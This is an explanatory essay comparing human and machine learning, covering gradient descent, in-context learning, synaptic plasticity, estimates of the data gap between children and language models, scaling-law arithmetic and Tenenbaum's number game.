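# Human and Machine Learning Compared: Few Examples, Fast Improvement and Play by Rules

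## What is compared: a brain that learns for life and a network that is trained

Human learning and machine learning are both ways of getting better at something through experience, and people have compared them since Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine might learn as a child does. The machine is now almost always a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units in which each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. Deep learning is the training of networks that have many layers of these units. Deep-learning systems can hold conversations, recognise objects and play chess, as people do, but they learn from far more data. An infant can learn a word from a single exposure and still know it a week later, according to *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026). A language model, which is a network that learns to predict text, is trained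 on more words than anyone could read in a lifetime. Researchers disagree about whether this gap means that networks learn in a different way from people or in the same way but less efficiently.

### Training a network

Before training, the weights are random numbers and the output is noise. Training then repeats one cycle, which starts when the network takes in an example and produces an output. A formula called the loss function expresses the distance between that output and the right answer as a single number. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates, for every weight at once, whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the loss, and each weight is then adjusted slightly in that direction. The adjustment is w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where w is a weight, L is the loss and η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent.

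Suppose the example is the phrase "she put the kettle on the", and the next word is "stove". If the network gives "stove" a probability of 0.10, the loss, commonly calculated as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 2.30. One correction might raise the probability to 0.11 and lower the loss to 2.21. A person who had misheard the sentence would fix the mistake, but the network changes only slightly before going on to the next example.

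The steps are small because the same weights serve every example, so a step large enough to fit one sentence perfectly would spoil the fit to others. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, gives good convergence and generalisation as the reasons for a low learning rate. Even small steps can undo earlier learning if the examples come in the wrong order. In *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024), Russin, Pavlick and Frank trained a network on all the members of one category and then all the members of another, and its accuracy on the first collapsed during the second block. Shuffling the examples prevented this "catastrophic forgetting". Some of deep learning's need for data therefore comes from the training procedure, whatever the task.

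Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, on a broad body of data and before any particular task. Language models pretrain on text, which is split into tokens of roughly three quarters of an English word each. The network learns to predict the next token, and nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the correct answer. If a recipe begins "whisk the eggs until", for example, the answer is the next word in the recipe. From enough recipes the network learns some cookery as well as grammar, since both improve its predictions. In *The New Associationism*, Daniel Rothschild (2026) finds this mechanism less surprising than its result, which is that such a simple exercise, at sufficient scale, produces a network that can translate, summarise and hold a general conversation.

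In reinforcement learning, the learner gets a score instead of the right answer. Someone new to a city learns this way when they try several routes to work and keep to the quicker ones, without ever being shown the best route. For a program that learns chess, the score is the result of the game, which arrives after dozens of moves and doesn't show which of them mattered. As Rothschild explains, the usual solution is to turn the problem back into prediction. The network learns to estimate how promising a position is, using its later estimates as targets for its earlier ones. If it rates a position at 50 per cent and the position two moves on at 70 per cent, training raises the first figure slightly. This takes a great many games, because every example requires a new attempt and the early estimates are almost worthless. Developers of language models now add a stage of reinforcement learning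 after pretraining, largely on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

A trained language model can also pick up a task from its current input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In an example from Russin and colleagues, a model given "strawberry, red; banana, yellow; plum" will usually continue with a colour. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) expresses the general form as y ~ p(y | P, x; θ), meaning that the model draws its answer y from a distribution that depends on the worked examples P, the new question x and the fixed weights θ.

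OpenAI's researchers gave an early demonstration in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They showed GPT-3 one example that a person had completed, then gave it definitions of invented words and asked for a sentence using each. Every sentence used its word correctly or at least plausibly. For the invented verb "screeg", the model even supplied a past tense, "screeghed". Model size mattered a good deal. When *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) repeated the exercise with OPT, a model of 1.3 billion weights, the reply for "farduddle" (to jump up and down very fast) merely restated the definition. The ability first appeared in models of around 100 billion weights, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the threshold has been falling since.

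Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the examples in the prompt as activating the relevant part of what the model already knows. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reserves the term "true" in-context learning for tasks that did not occur in pretraining. The word "farduddle" was presumably absent from GPT-3's training data, but the data included thousands of passages that define a word and then use it. People's fast learning could also be said to draw on what they already know. Russin and colleagues mention an expert violinist who, handed a mandolin for the first time, quickly works out how the strings are tuned. The violinist can do this in minutes because of something like 10,000 hours of earlier practice.

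In-context learning also lasts only as long as the input does. A model that learns someone's filing system in one conversation does not store it in its weights, so the person will have to explain it again in the next conversation unless the surrounding software saves a note.

### A brain that learns while it acts

A brain keeps learning throughout life. Neurons pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses, and the strength of a synapse changes with use. The best-known account of how this happens is Hebb's rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. In its usual form, given in *Computational analysis of learning in young and ageing brains* (2025), the connection between two neurons strengthens when both are repeatedly active at the same time. Physiologists have since found both lasting strengthening, called long-term potentiation, and lasting weakening, called long-term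 depression. *Interplay of hippocampal long-term potentiation and long-term depression in enabling memory representations* (Hagena and Manahan-Vaughan, 2024) reports that these changes can persist for days and weeks in living rodents.

Most neuroscientists take such changes in synapses to be the main cellular basis of memory; Panuccio, Petrosini and Berretta (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity and the Neurobiology of Learning and Memory*, call this widely recognised. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026) collects objections to this view, several of them from a list by Gershman. Two neurons must fire within about 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other to alter a synapse, yet animals learn to connect events that are hours apart. Most of the small spines that carry synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, are replaced every two weeks, yet memories last much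 longer. These objections concern where and how the brain stores memories. They do not contradict the fact on which the comparison with machines depends, that ordinary activity changes the brain lastingly.

A cook who burns the onions learns a little from the mistake, but the language model that helps with the recipe keeps the same weights until its developers train it again.

Rothschild adds that the learning algorithms of deep learning have no known biological implementation. But brains and networks may be more alike at a more abstract level. Many neuroscientists hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts itself when the prediction fails, which also roughly describes pretraining. Whether brains and networks learn "in the same way" therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

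### What "few examples" leaves out

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* treats it as one definition of intelligence. The measured amount of data or experience depends on when counting begins.

An adult learning a new card game from a friend may play passably after ten minutes of explanation and three practice hands. Three hands is a tiny sample, but the adult already knew that cards have suits and ranks, that players take turns and hide their hands, and that the other players want to win. The adult could also count and understand the friend's English. Someone who had played whist for years would need even less practice, and a four-year-old might not manage in thirty hands. A network with random weights starts with none of this knowledge,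 while a pretrained language model has already been trained on every rulebook in its training text. The number of hands a learner needs is therefore informative only alongside a description of what it had learned before.

A learner's prior is what it assumes or already knows before it sees the data for a task. Every learner needs one. In *Rethinking supervised learning*, Hernandez-Garcia (2020) bases this claim on the "no free lunch" theorem: averaged over all the ways the data could be arranged, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other. A method does well only because its assumptions suit the world it is used in. People get some of these assumptions from evolution and the rest from experience, above all in childhood.

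François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, put the point into a formula. Let H be the length of the shortest computer program that performs the task at a chosen level of skill, and let H′ be the length of the shortest program that produces such a solution when it can draw on everything in the learner at the outset. The learner's prior for that task is then (H − H′) / H. With invented figures, if a program for passable play takes 1,000 bits from nothing and only 100 bits given what a whist player knows, the whist player's prior is 0.9. For the random network it is close to zero. Chollet measures experience on the same scale, as the new and relevant information that the learner receives in practice, and defines intelligence, roughly, as

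skill × difficulty of generalisation / (prior + experience),

averaged over a range of tasks. Anyone can raise the skill on top by piling up what is underneath, and Chollet describes developers who do this as "buying" performance. Nobody can work out these quantities for a real person or a real network. Chollet accepts that measuring prior knowledge in full is impractical, and recommends comparing only learners whose priors are similar, on the same tasks and up to the same fixed level of skill.

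Generalisation, the remaining term in the formula, means performing well on cases that differ from those already learned. Chollet distinguishes degrees of it. An image classifier that recognises new photographs of cats after training on many labelled ones shows local generalisation. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would show broad generalisation. A learner with extreme generalisation could handle tasks that share only abstract features with anything it had met. In 2019, Chollet credited only humans, and possibly other animals, with this ability.

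People's ability to generalise has limits too, and Hernandez-Garcia thinks machine-learning researchers exaggerate it. Adults are poor at recognising upside-down faces, although turning a picture over adds no new information. A Spanish speaker can pick up much of Italian with little effort, but knowing Spanish helps very little with Mandarin.

### Telling degree from kind

Arguments about people and machines often treat three separate questions as one: how much data a learner needs, what mechanism does the learning, and how good the final skill is. A chess program trained against copies of itself plays better than any human, but its skill doesn't show how many games it needed, and neither the skill nor the number of games shows whether the mechanism resembles anything in a grandmaster's brain. Patel gives a commercial example. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming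 a competent programmer would be impractical to train, but a company can train a model that way and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

A similar distinction appears in the theory of learning curves, which plot a learner's error against the amount of data it has seen. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) splits this error into two parts. Final skill depends on the first part, which reflects the limits of what the learner could ever represent and remains however much data arrives. Sample efficiency depends mostly on the second, which reflects incomplete experience and shrinks as the data grows.

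If people and networks differ only in degree, the gap between them should shrink when the same method is scaled up or given better priors or data. A difference in kind should persist when prior experience and input are matched, and should show in the shape of the learning curve, the errors and the transfer to new cases.

The shape of the curve matters because a slower learner of the same sort would trace the same curve stretched by a constant factor, needing, for example, ten times as much data to reach each level of skill. A different slope is stronger evidence that the learners are of different sorts. If one learner's error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, it needs four times as much data to halve its error. If another's falls with the fourth root, it needs sixteen times as much, so the gap in the data they need widens as the required level of skill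 rises.

Learners with the same score can differ in the errors they make. The best models now come close to solving Chollet's ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) therefore compared the mistakes of people and models on the 56 puzzles where people and every version of every model had made at least one error. Like people, the models tended to infer rules that were too simple, and weaker models, or models allowed less computation, simplified more. People and models seem to differ in degree rather than in kind, at least on these puzzles.

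*Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (Huber, Mast and Wichmann, 2024) is a good model for how to test transfer and match conditions. The experimenters generated three families of unfamiliar three-dimensional objects and had twelve people and six networks learn to tell the families apart using the same 36 still images and the same right-or-wrong feedback. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to stand in for an adult's years of visual experience. After each of six rounds, the learners were tested on 51 images they had not seen before. The networks needed about as much data as the people. But the people did nearly as well on new images as on the training images from the start, whereas the networks first learned the training images and only later carried that learning over to new ones, a difference that a comparison of final scores would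 have missed. The human learning curve should be read with some caution, since the experimenters excluded five of the twelve participants, most of them for showing no sign of learning.

The test can mislead in both directions. A learner may fail because of how the experimenter set the task. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites Firestone's distinction between performance, which is what a test records, and competence, which is what the learner could do under fair conditions. A shrinking gap can also mislead, because a network with enough built-in knowledge of one card game needs no practice. This is another case of what Chollet calls "bought" performance. "Better priors" are evidence for a difference of degree only when they are general, like those a person also brings to many other tasks.

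Nor has anyone given a network the equivalent of a whole human upbringing. The 2026 forum post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that it is unfair to compare a self-driving network with a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours, because the teenager is adjusting a system that has had nearly two decades of pretraining. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that machines would still do worse in a fair comparison. He wrote that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive real cars in thirty hours. The post's author agreed that some algorithmic ideas are missing. The author still put the chance at about 60 per cent that a much larger version of an existing method could drive as well as a person after some two years of varied driving experience, though nobody has run either experiment.

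## Counting the data: how large the gap is and what could explain it

The largest estimates of the gap come from counting words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, 15 waking hours a day, for eighteen years, which makes about 200 million words. Patel says frontier models, the most capable of their day, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference close to a millionfold.

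A million is the top of the range and requires a corpus of 200 trillion tokens. Ten trillion tokens divided by 200 million is 50,000. Few companies publish the totals for their best models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek does. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of its two new models trained on 33 trillion tokens, or 165,000 times Patel's figure for a person. Patel counts each word as one token, but at three quarters of a word per token, 200 million words are about 267 million tokens, which lowers DeepSeek's ratio to about 124,000. The human total is also uncertain. Samuel Knoche's *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* extrapolates from recordings of young children to tens of millions of words by the age of twelve, which would raise the ratio again. Still, no plausible choice of figures brings the ratio for a frontier model below the tens of thousands.

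Patel also compares learner drivers with self-driving cars. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, or 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. By Knoche's figures, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised system. Those are roughly 330,000 and 17 million times the teenager's distance. Patel expects the objection that the teenager has also spent sixteen years learning how objects move, and he answers that counting all of those years still leaves a factor of at least 1,000 to 10,000. Sixteen years contain about 88,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's miles would take about 3,800 times as long as that, which fits Patel's claim, but Waymo's would take only about 76 times as long. These mileages don't exactly measure how much data the cars needed to learn, since cars keep adding miles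 once they can drive, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Unlike an untrained network, a newborn does not start with random weights. Defenders of deep learning often argue that evolution served as pretraining, on far more experience than any company's data, and that childhood is only the last stage of training. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but the correct figure is about 750 megabytes. Each of the roughly 3 billion base pairs is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. Patel's figure would be right for a text file that uses a whole byte for each letter of the sequence. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page from Wellesley College, gives a similar figure of about 700 megabytes.

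The correction helps Patel's argument. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits each, they fill 800 gigabytes, about a thousand times the size of the genome. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, which would take up at least 12,500 gigabytes at one bit each. Most of the genome can't store knowledge about the world, because it also has to specify how to build the body. The genes couldn't contain a language either. *AI Learning Efficiency* points out that they don't vary with the language people speak, so any linguistic information in them would have to suit Korean and Spanish equally well.

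However, a genome can save a learner a great deal of data without storing any weights. Frank (2023) suggests that evolution may have given infants some "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, or that the brain's initial wiring may constrain learning so that such knowledge forms quickly. Patel thinks evolution probably found good hyperparameters (settings of the learning process, such as the learning rate) and good loss functions. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher whom Patel interviewed, considers the loss functions more important. Knoche discusses the closely related idea that the genome specifies rewards such as hunger, pain, social approval and curiosity. A taste for novelty may take very little code to specify, and it would steer infants towards whatever they have not yet learned.

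The genome is therefore too small for us to inherit weights, but we can't infer much from its size about how much data an inherited way of learning could save. Engineers may also find the human rewards hard to copy, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at them, with each animal's life as a single trial. Knoche expects a few of these rewards, such as curiosity, to be compact and easy to rediscover, and the rest to take a lot of computation.

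Another of Patel's replies grants that evolution might account for pretraining. An educated adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, yet developers pay hundreds of experts for examples of each skill they want to add to a pretrained model. Knoche points out that a model can use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading the documentation once. But that is in-context learning, which doesn't last beyond the conversation, and developers pay for examples to teach skills that have to last.

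### What the senses add

Children take in much more than words. Patel accepts that all the senses together might supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would be 3,300 times a person's data if the person received the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, and 330 times if they received 100 billion.

Measured in bits, the child may even receive more data than a language model. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours that a child has been awake by the age of four. The result is about 1,150 terabytes, or 57 times the 20 terabytes that 10 trillion tokens of text occupy. Knoche considers this estimate far too high. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre, not 10 bytes, and he counts two eyes as 1.2 because they see mostly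 the same scene. With a million fibres per eye, that gives 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the 200 million seconds that a twelve-year-old has been awake. This is still 15 times the 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits in a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits of information per token.

The factor of 15 overstates how much more data the child receives. Knoche's figure for text counts only what would remain after removing everything predictable, while his figure for vision includes redundant input, as he notes, such as long hours of looking at the same bedroom ceiling. If the text is counted at its full stored size, the child's lead falls to a factor of about 4.

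Both Patel and Byrnes answer that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes estimates that vision makes up more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5 per cent, though he gave these figures from memory and warns that the method of calculation is controversial. Deafblind people are also about as capable as others at tasks where sight and hearing are not directly relevant. If his percentages and Knoche's figure for the eye are roughly right, a deafblind twelve-year-old has received at most about 1.2 × 10¹³ bits, a thirteenth of the amount in the text corpus.

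This is good evidence that the volume of visual data doesn't explain human learning. It is much weaker evidence that the senses contribute nothing. A blind child could learn through touch and movement much of what others learn through sight, and 10¹³ bits is still thousands of times more than 200 million words contain. Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but that is doubtful for a child in a signing family, who sees language all day. Byrnes adds that anyone who counts what a child sees should also count the images in the models' training data.

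### Brain size and the scaling laws

Larger networks need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain seems to be larger than any of them. Patel compares its 100 trillion synapses with an estimated 5 trillion weights for a frontier model. Knoche instead uses 150 trillion synapses and a rumoured 10 trillion weights for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Published weight counts are lower, at 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's model and 2.8 trillion for K3, which Kimi (2026) announced as the first open model of that size. If one synapse counts as one weight, the brain is between ten and a hundred times as large as these models.

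Scaling laws, which are equations fitted to the results of many training runs, give an estimate of how much data this could save. The best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model that its researchers trained to test it:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and tokens, and A, B, a and b are constants found by experiment. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

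Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger network means fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best compromise by setting the slope of the loss to zero, which gives

a · A/Nᵃ = b · B/Dᵇ.

At that point the network-size term equals b/a times the data term, so the two together come to (1 + b/a) · B/Dᵇ. Suppose now that the network becomes infinitely large. Its term vanishes, and a smaller amount of data D′ is enough for the same loss as before, provided that B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) · B/Dᵇ. Rearranged, this is

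D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the 2022 exponents, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, an infinitely large network would need 8.5 times less data (1.840 to the power 3.51). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the 2022 fit was poor, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, reduce the saving to a factor of 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted another set of runs with both exponents equal to 0.3527, which also gives 7.1. Patel's "factor of ~10" therefore slightly overstates the saving. A 7.1-fold saving would cut DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens to 4.6 trillion, still 23,000 times Patel's figure for a person.

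Patel's claim that other constants would not change the nature of the result holds only for exponents near the measured ones. When a and b are equal, the saving is 2^(1/b), which is about 7 for an exponent of 0.35 but about 1,000 for 0.1.

The calculation also starts from a network with the best balance between size and data. Developers often train a smaller network for longer because it takes less computing to run afterwards, and such a network would gain more from extra weights. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them on any one token. Under the corrected fit, making it infinitely large would reduce the data it needs by a factor of 8 if all the weights count, or 77 if only the active ones do. Neither figure is exact, because the law describes networks that use every weight on every token. Even with a 77-fold reduction, the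 model would still use about 2,000 times as much data as a person.

Applying such a law to a brain requires several assumptions, the first being that a synapse is equivalent to one weight. Knoche cites work by Beniaguev and colleagues in which an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron, so a synapse might be equivalent to more than one weight. Byrnes has argued that much of this complexity may do nothing useful, just as a real transistor takes 22 parameters to describe physically but only switches on and off in a computer.

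A second assumption is that the equation holds far outside the range where anyone has tested it. The corrected Chinchilla fit recommends about 20 tokens for every weight, whereas the brain has around 500,000 synapses for every word that a person has met by adulthood. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five runs with the fewest tokens per weight out of their fit, and some of these had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other runs that used similar compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law's predictions get worse as runs get larger than those used for the fit. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) trace part of the error to the plus sign between the law's two terms, which implies that network size and data act independently. They measured an interaction between the two, and found that the law's errors occur mostly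 where one is large and the other small, as in a brain.

Their remedy is to raise the sum of the two terms to a power k. This doesn't change the best compromise, so the formula for the saving still applies. Their fitted exponents give savings of between 2.6 and 8.6, so the argument from size still fails after the correction.

The third assumption is the hardest to defend. All of these fits describe one family of networks trained by one method. A brain that learned by another method would have other constants, or would not follow the equation at all. Patel himself infers that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The calculation supports a narrower conclusion, that making today's networks larger without changing how they are trained would not bring their need for data down to a person's.

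It also holds fixed the loss, which measures how well a network predicts the next token. People are poor at this, and Knoche notes that the language models of 2022 were already better at it. No person, then, reaches a network's present loss on 200 million words, so the amount of text a network needs to keep that loss is probably more than it would need to match a person.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how far extra computation can replace data. They trained networks on 200 million tokens, about Patel's figure for a childhood, with no limit on computation. Under the standard recipe, the networks began to memorise the text after too many passes over it, and a network of 1.4 billion weights did worse than one of 600 million. When the researchers strengthened the penalty on large weights, to as much as 30 times the usual level, larger networks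 did steadily better. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks improved results further. The researchers extrapolate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination of these methods, even with unlimited computation.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold saving in data from the same kind of averaging, using networks totalling 18 billion weights and 100 million tokens of text. These savings come largely from changes in training, so the Chinchilla figures are not a limit for neural networks in general. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* goes further and proposes that brains learn efficiently because they are hugely oversized networks that learn at very high rates from small, varied sets of data. This is a hypothesis, and it would have to explain a gap of thousands of times, which is far larger than a tenfold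 saving.

### The case that the gap dissolves

Knoche argues that several ordinary causes together explain the gap, not size alone: people's prior knowledge, inherited rewards, larger brains, and methods that developers already have but make little use of. The most important of these methods is the world model, a learner's internal account of how its surroundings work. A learner that has one can practise in imagination and so get more out of each real experience. Knoche's example is Dreamer 4, a program that learned to simulate the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised inside its own simulation. It collected diamonds, which takes thousands of steps in the right order, without playing the real game during training. Language model training includes nothing comparable on a general scale.

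Developers have also had little reason to use less data, because new text has cost less than the computation needed to get more out of old text. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as having four times as much of it. Lee and colleagues first trained a network on 160 million tokens of grid patterns generated by simple rules, and it then learned real text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The patterns prepared it better than ten times as many tokens of web text did. Yang and colleagues had a model write new documents based on related pairs of documents in its own training data. This gave up to 60 per cent of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text.

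Such savings could multiply one another, but nobody has combined them all in one system, so Knoche's claim that together they account for most of the gap is a judgement. Byrnes also objects to counting some of them. People pay little attention to anything new while replaying a memory, so replay takes up part of a human lifetime and doesn't add to it. He thinks repeated passes over a text are useful to a company that is short of data, but somewhat irrelevant to comparing machines with people.

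Knoche attributes self-driving cars' need for so many miles mostly to the small size of their networks. The lack of a world model can't be the reason, because Waymo and Tesla already train their systems inside world models. But the network that steers the car has to run on the car's own computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. The brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. Frontier language models typically run on machines with about 1,100 gigabytes. On Knoche's account, a small network needs an enormous amount of driving to make up for its size, and more miles can only bring it closer to a limit set by the hardware.

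The car's computer limits the size of the network that drives, but the network that first learns from the data can be larger. Kim and colleagues trained eight networks, then trained a single network of one eighth their combined size to imitate them, and it kept 83 per cent of the improvement. A company could likewise train a large driving network on modest data and then train a small one to imitate it. If the size of the car's computer were the main obstacle, this should help a great deal, though how well it would work for driving is an open question.

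Byrnes rejects size as the explanation more directly. He argues that if any known general algorithm could learn to drive from something like a human upbringing plus 30 hours in real cars, somebody would have used it by now, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He anticipates two replies, that the result would be too big for a car and that the training would cost too much, and disagrees with both. Knoche answers that being too big for a car is a major factor, and that the missing method would probably need more computation of some kind.

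The lack of such an algorithm so far is some evidence that a principle is missing, because the commercial reward for the algorithm would be huge. But the algorithm would also be absent if the principle were already known and still took too much compute to run.

Byrnes and Knoche disagree about what remains to be discovered. Byrnes expects a new kind of reinforcement learning with world models, so efficient that a system with human abilities could be trained from scratch on something like one consumer graphics card. He thinks it is wrong to see the brain as a gigantic language model, though he concedes that the idea "hangs together". His reasons are that brains go on learning, that they don't learn by pure imitation as language models do in pretraining, and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. Knoche expects known methods to close most of the gap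 with more computation, and estimates that training such a system would take at least a thousand times more than the best consumer card can provide.

### What a total can settle

The ratio between a child's total data and a model's depends heavily on the unit. Our World in Data's *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) counts words for language models, images for vision systems and time steps for game-playing programs, and states that only systems within the same domain are directly comparable. Comparing a child with a language model crosses domains, so the same child can have 100,000 times less data than a model when counted in words and 15 times more when counted in bits.

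A company may also use more data than its network needs. The 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's model are an upper limit, perhaps a loose one, on the data required for its skills. The model also learned more subjects than a person does. It can answer questions on medicine, tax law and chemistry in many languages, while the person with 200 million words may know one trade and one or two languages. The total doesn't show how much of the text went into this breadth and how much into the skills that the model and the person share. Developers will have more reason to find out as text becomes scarce. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3 per cent a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold.

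The human total also shows that at least one kind of learner can become fluent on a few hundred million words, together with whatever it inherits and perceives. *AI Learning Efficiency* argues that a machine could reach reasonable language ability without billions of tokens only by building on a network already trained on more data or by learning with techniques other than the usual ones.

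## Theoretical arguments that learning from few examples needs a different kind of learner

A learner that needs only a few examples must bring something to the task that makes up for the missing data. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several candidates, and some of them doubt that a neural network can acquire what is needed through the usual training. Their arguments are easier to judge against a case small enough to calculate, such as one the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum devised in the 1990s.

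### Four numbers in the number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum tested eight people on a game in which a computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the others. The player sees a few accepted numbers and has to guess the rest. After seeing only 16, people gave most other numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9 and 17 a little above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected almost everything else.

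The four examples don't rule out a program that accepts every even number, but they make it improbable. The range contains 50 even numbers and only 6 powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). If the examples are random picks from the accepted numbers, the chance of picking 16 is 1 in 50 under "even numbers" and 1 in 6 under "powers of two". Each example therefore favours the smaller set by 50/6, or about 8.3, and the factors multiply. The odds are 69 to 1 after two examples, 579 to 1 after three, and after four

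(50/6)⁴ ≈ 4,800 to 1.

If a hypothesis h covers |h| numbers, the probability of n particular examples under h is 1/|h|ⁿ when h covers them all, and zero otherwise. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

The result depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose somebody had picked four numbers from the whole range and the program had accepted all four. Both hypotheses would have predicted this, so the examples would not favour either. The way parents teach a word is closer to Tenenbaum's version of the game. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, points out that they say "look at the cute dog" and hardly ever "look at that non-dog". A child who assumes that the examples come from the set of dogs can learn from them without being told what isn't a dog.

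Murphy also shows that the size principle is not enough on its own. "Powers of two except 32" covers only 5 numbers, so the four examples are about twice as likely under it as under "powers of two", a ratio of (6/5)⁴. Under "these four numbers and no others", they are about 5 times as likely as under "powers of two". People dismiss such hypotheses as contrived before they look at any evidence, and that judgement is a prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after the examples is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the examples under that hypothesis. A player who initially finds "powers of two" 1,000 times as plausible as the version without 32 will still prefer it by about 480 to 1 after seeing the examples.

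A player with no such preferences could not generalize from the four examples. For every set that contains the examples and 32 but not 33, another set of the same size contains 33 instead of 32. A player who considered all sets equally plausible would therefore have to rate 32 and 33 as equally likely to belong until one of them turned up.

The exact strength of a prior matters less than having the right hypothesis available. If a player at first considers "even numbers" 1,000 times as plausible as "powers of two", four examples are enough to reverse the preference, and seven are enough if the ratio is a million to one. But no number of examples will persuade the player of a hypothesis they never consider.

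Tenenbaum's computer model of the players used 5,083 hypotheses, including primes, squares, multiples of small numbers and every run of consecutive numbers. It averaged their predictions, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis, and accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. A version that always used the smallest set accounted for 47 per cent. Because Tenenbaum supplied the list of hypotheses, which he modelled on the way people group the digits from 0 to 9, the result is good evidence about how people use their hypotheses but very little evidence about how they acquired them.

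### Thoughts made of reusable parts

A learner could build hypotheses as needed from a small set of simpler ideas, since nobody could store in advance every idea they will ever need. For example, "powers of two except 32" combines three simpler ideas. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, argued that all thought has this combinatorial structure and that neural networks lack it.

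Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property they called systematicity. Someone who had learned English by memorising a huge phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that it is raining. Real speakers don't have such gaps in their grammar. If the mind builds both thoughts about John from the same parts, that is enough to explain why there are no gaps. But a network learns from how often things occur together, so it could in principle learn one thought and miss the other.

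Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about the structure of the mind, but a learner that reuses parts would also need much less data. With 50 names, a verb like "loves" makes 50 × 49 = 2,450 sentences about two different people. A learner that memorizes whole sentences has to see every one of them, while a learner that combines words can understand them all once it knows the names and the verb.

The argument's weak point is that systems of symbols and rules don't guarantee systematicity any more than networks do. A programmer could write a grammar that allows "John" as the subject of "loves" but not as its object, so something else must explain why people learn the general rule. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, also replied that researchers had already built networks with structured representations, so such representations could not be what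 divided the two sides.

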